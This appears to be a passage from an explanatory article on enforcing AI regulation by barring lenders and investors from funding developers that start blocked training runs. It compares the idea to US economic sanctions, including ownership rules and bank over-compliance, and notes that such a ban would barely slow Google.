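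A law could avoid much of that trouble by cutting off new funding only for developers that broke a direct rule. The AI agency would list any developer that started a blocked training run, and lenders and investors could not give it new money until it complied. A company that sold AI services to hospitals could still borrow, as long as the money didn't pay for a listed developer's computing power.

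For some developers, a funding ban would be a stronger threat than a fine. Anthropic's June proposal included penalties that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). A fine of 5 percent of OpenAI's recent annualized revenue would be about $2.5 billion. A funding ban could stop the company from completing the $20 billion share sale it was seeking in November.

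Economic sanctions already work in a similar way. The US Treasury publishes a list of people and companies with whom Americans generally may not do business. The restrictions also cover any company at least half owned by listed people, even if the company itself is not listed. A similar rule for AI would cover a special-purpose vehicle that a developer owned. It would also need to cover loans for sites the developer rents.

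Sanctions apply to investment funds and insurers as well as banks, so a borrower can't avoid them by moving to private credit. They can also influence foreign lenders. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling transactions that violated American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In December 2023, the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that supported Russia's arms industry, and many banks in Turkey and China then delayed or refused Russian payments.

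Banks often go further than sanctions require. Charities working in Syria struggled to move money even when the law allowed it, because banks feared making a mistake. Under an AI funding ban, a cautious bank might likewise refuse to serve a medical company that rented computing power in the same building as a listed developer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating which loans and payments remained legal.

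A funding ban would still do little to slow Google, which could keep training on chips it already owned. The AI agency would need the power to order Google to stop, with fines or criminal penalties if it refused.
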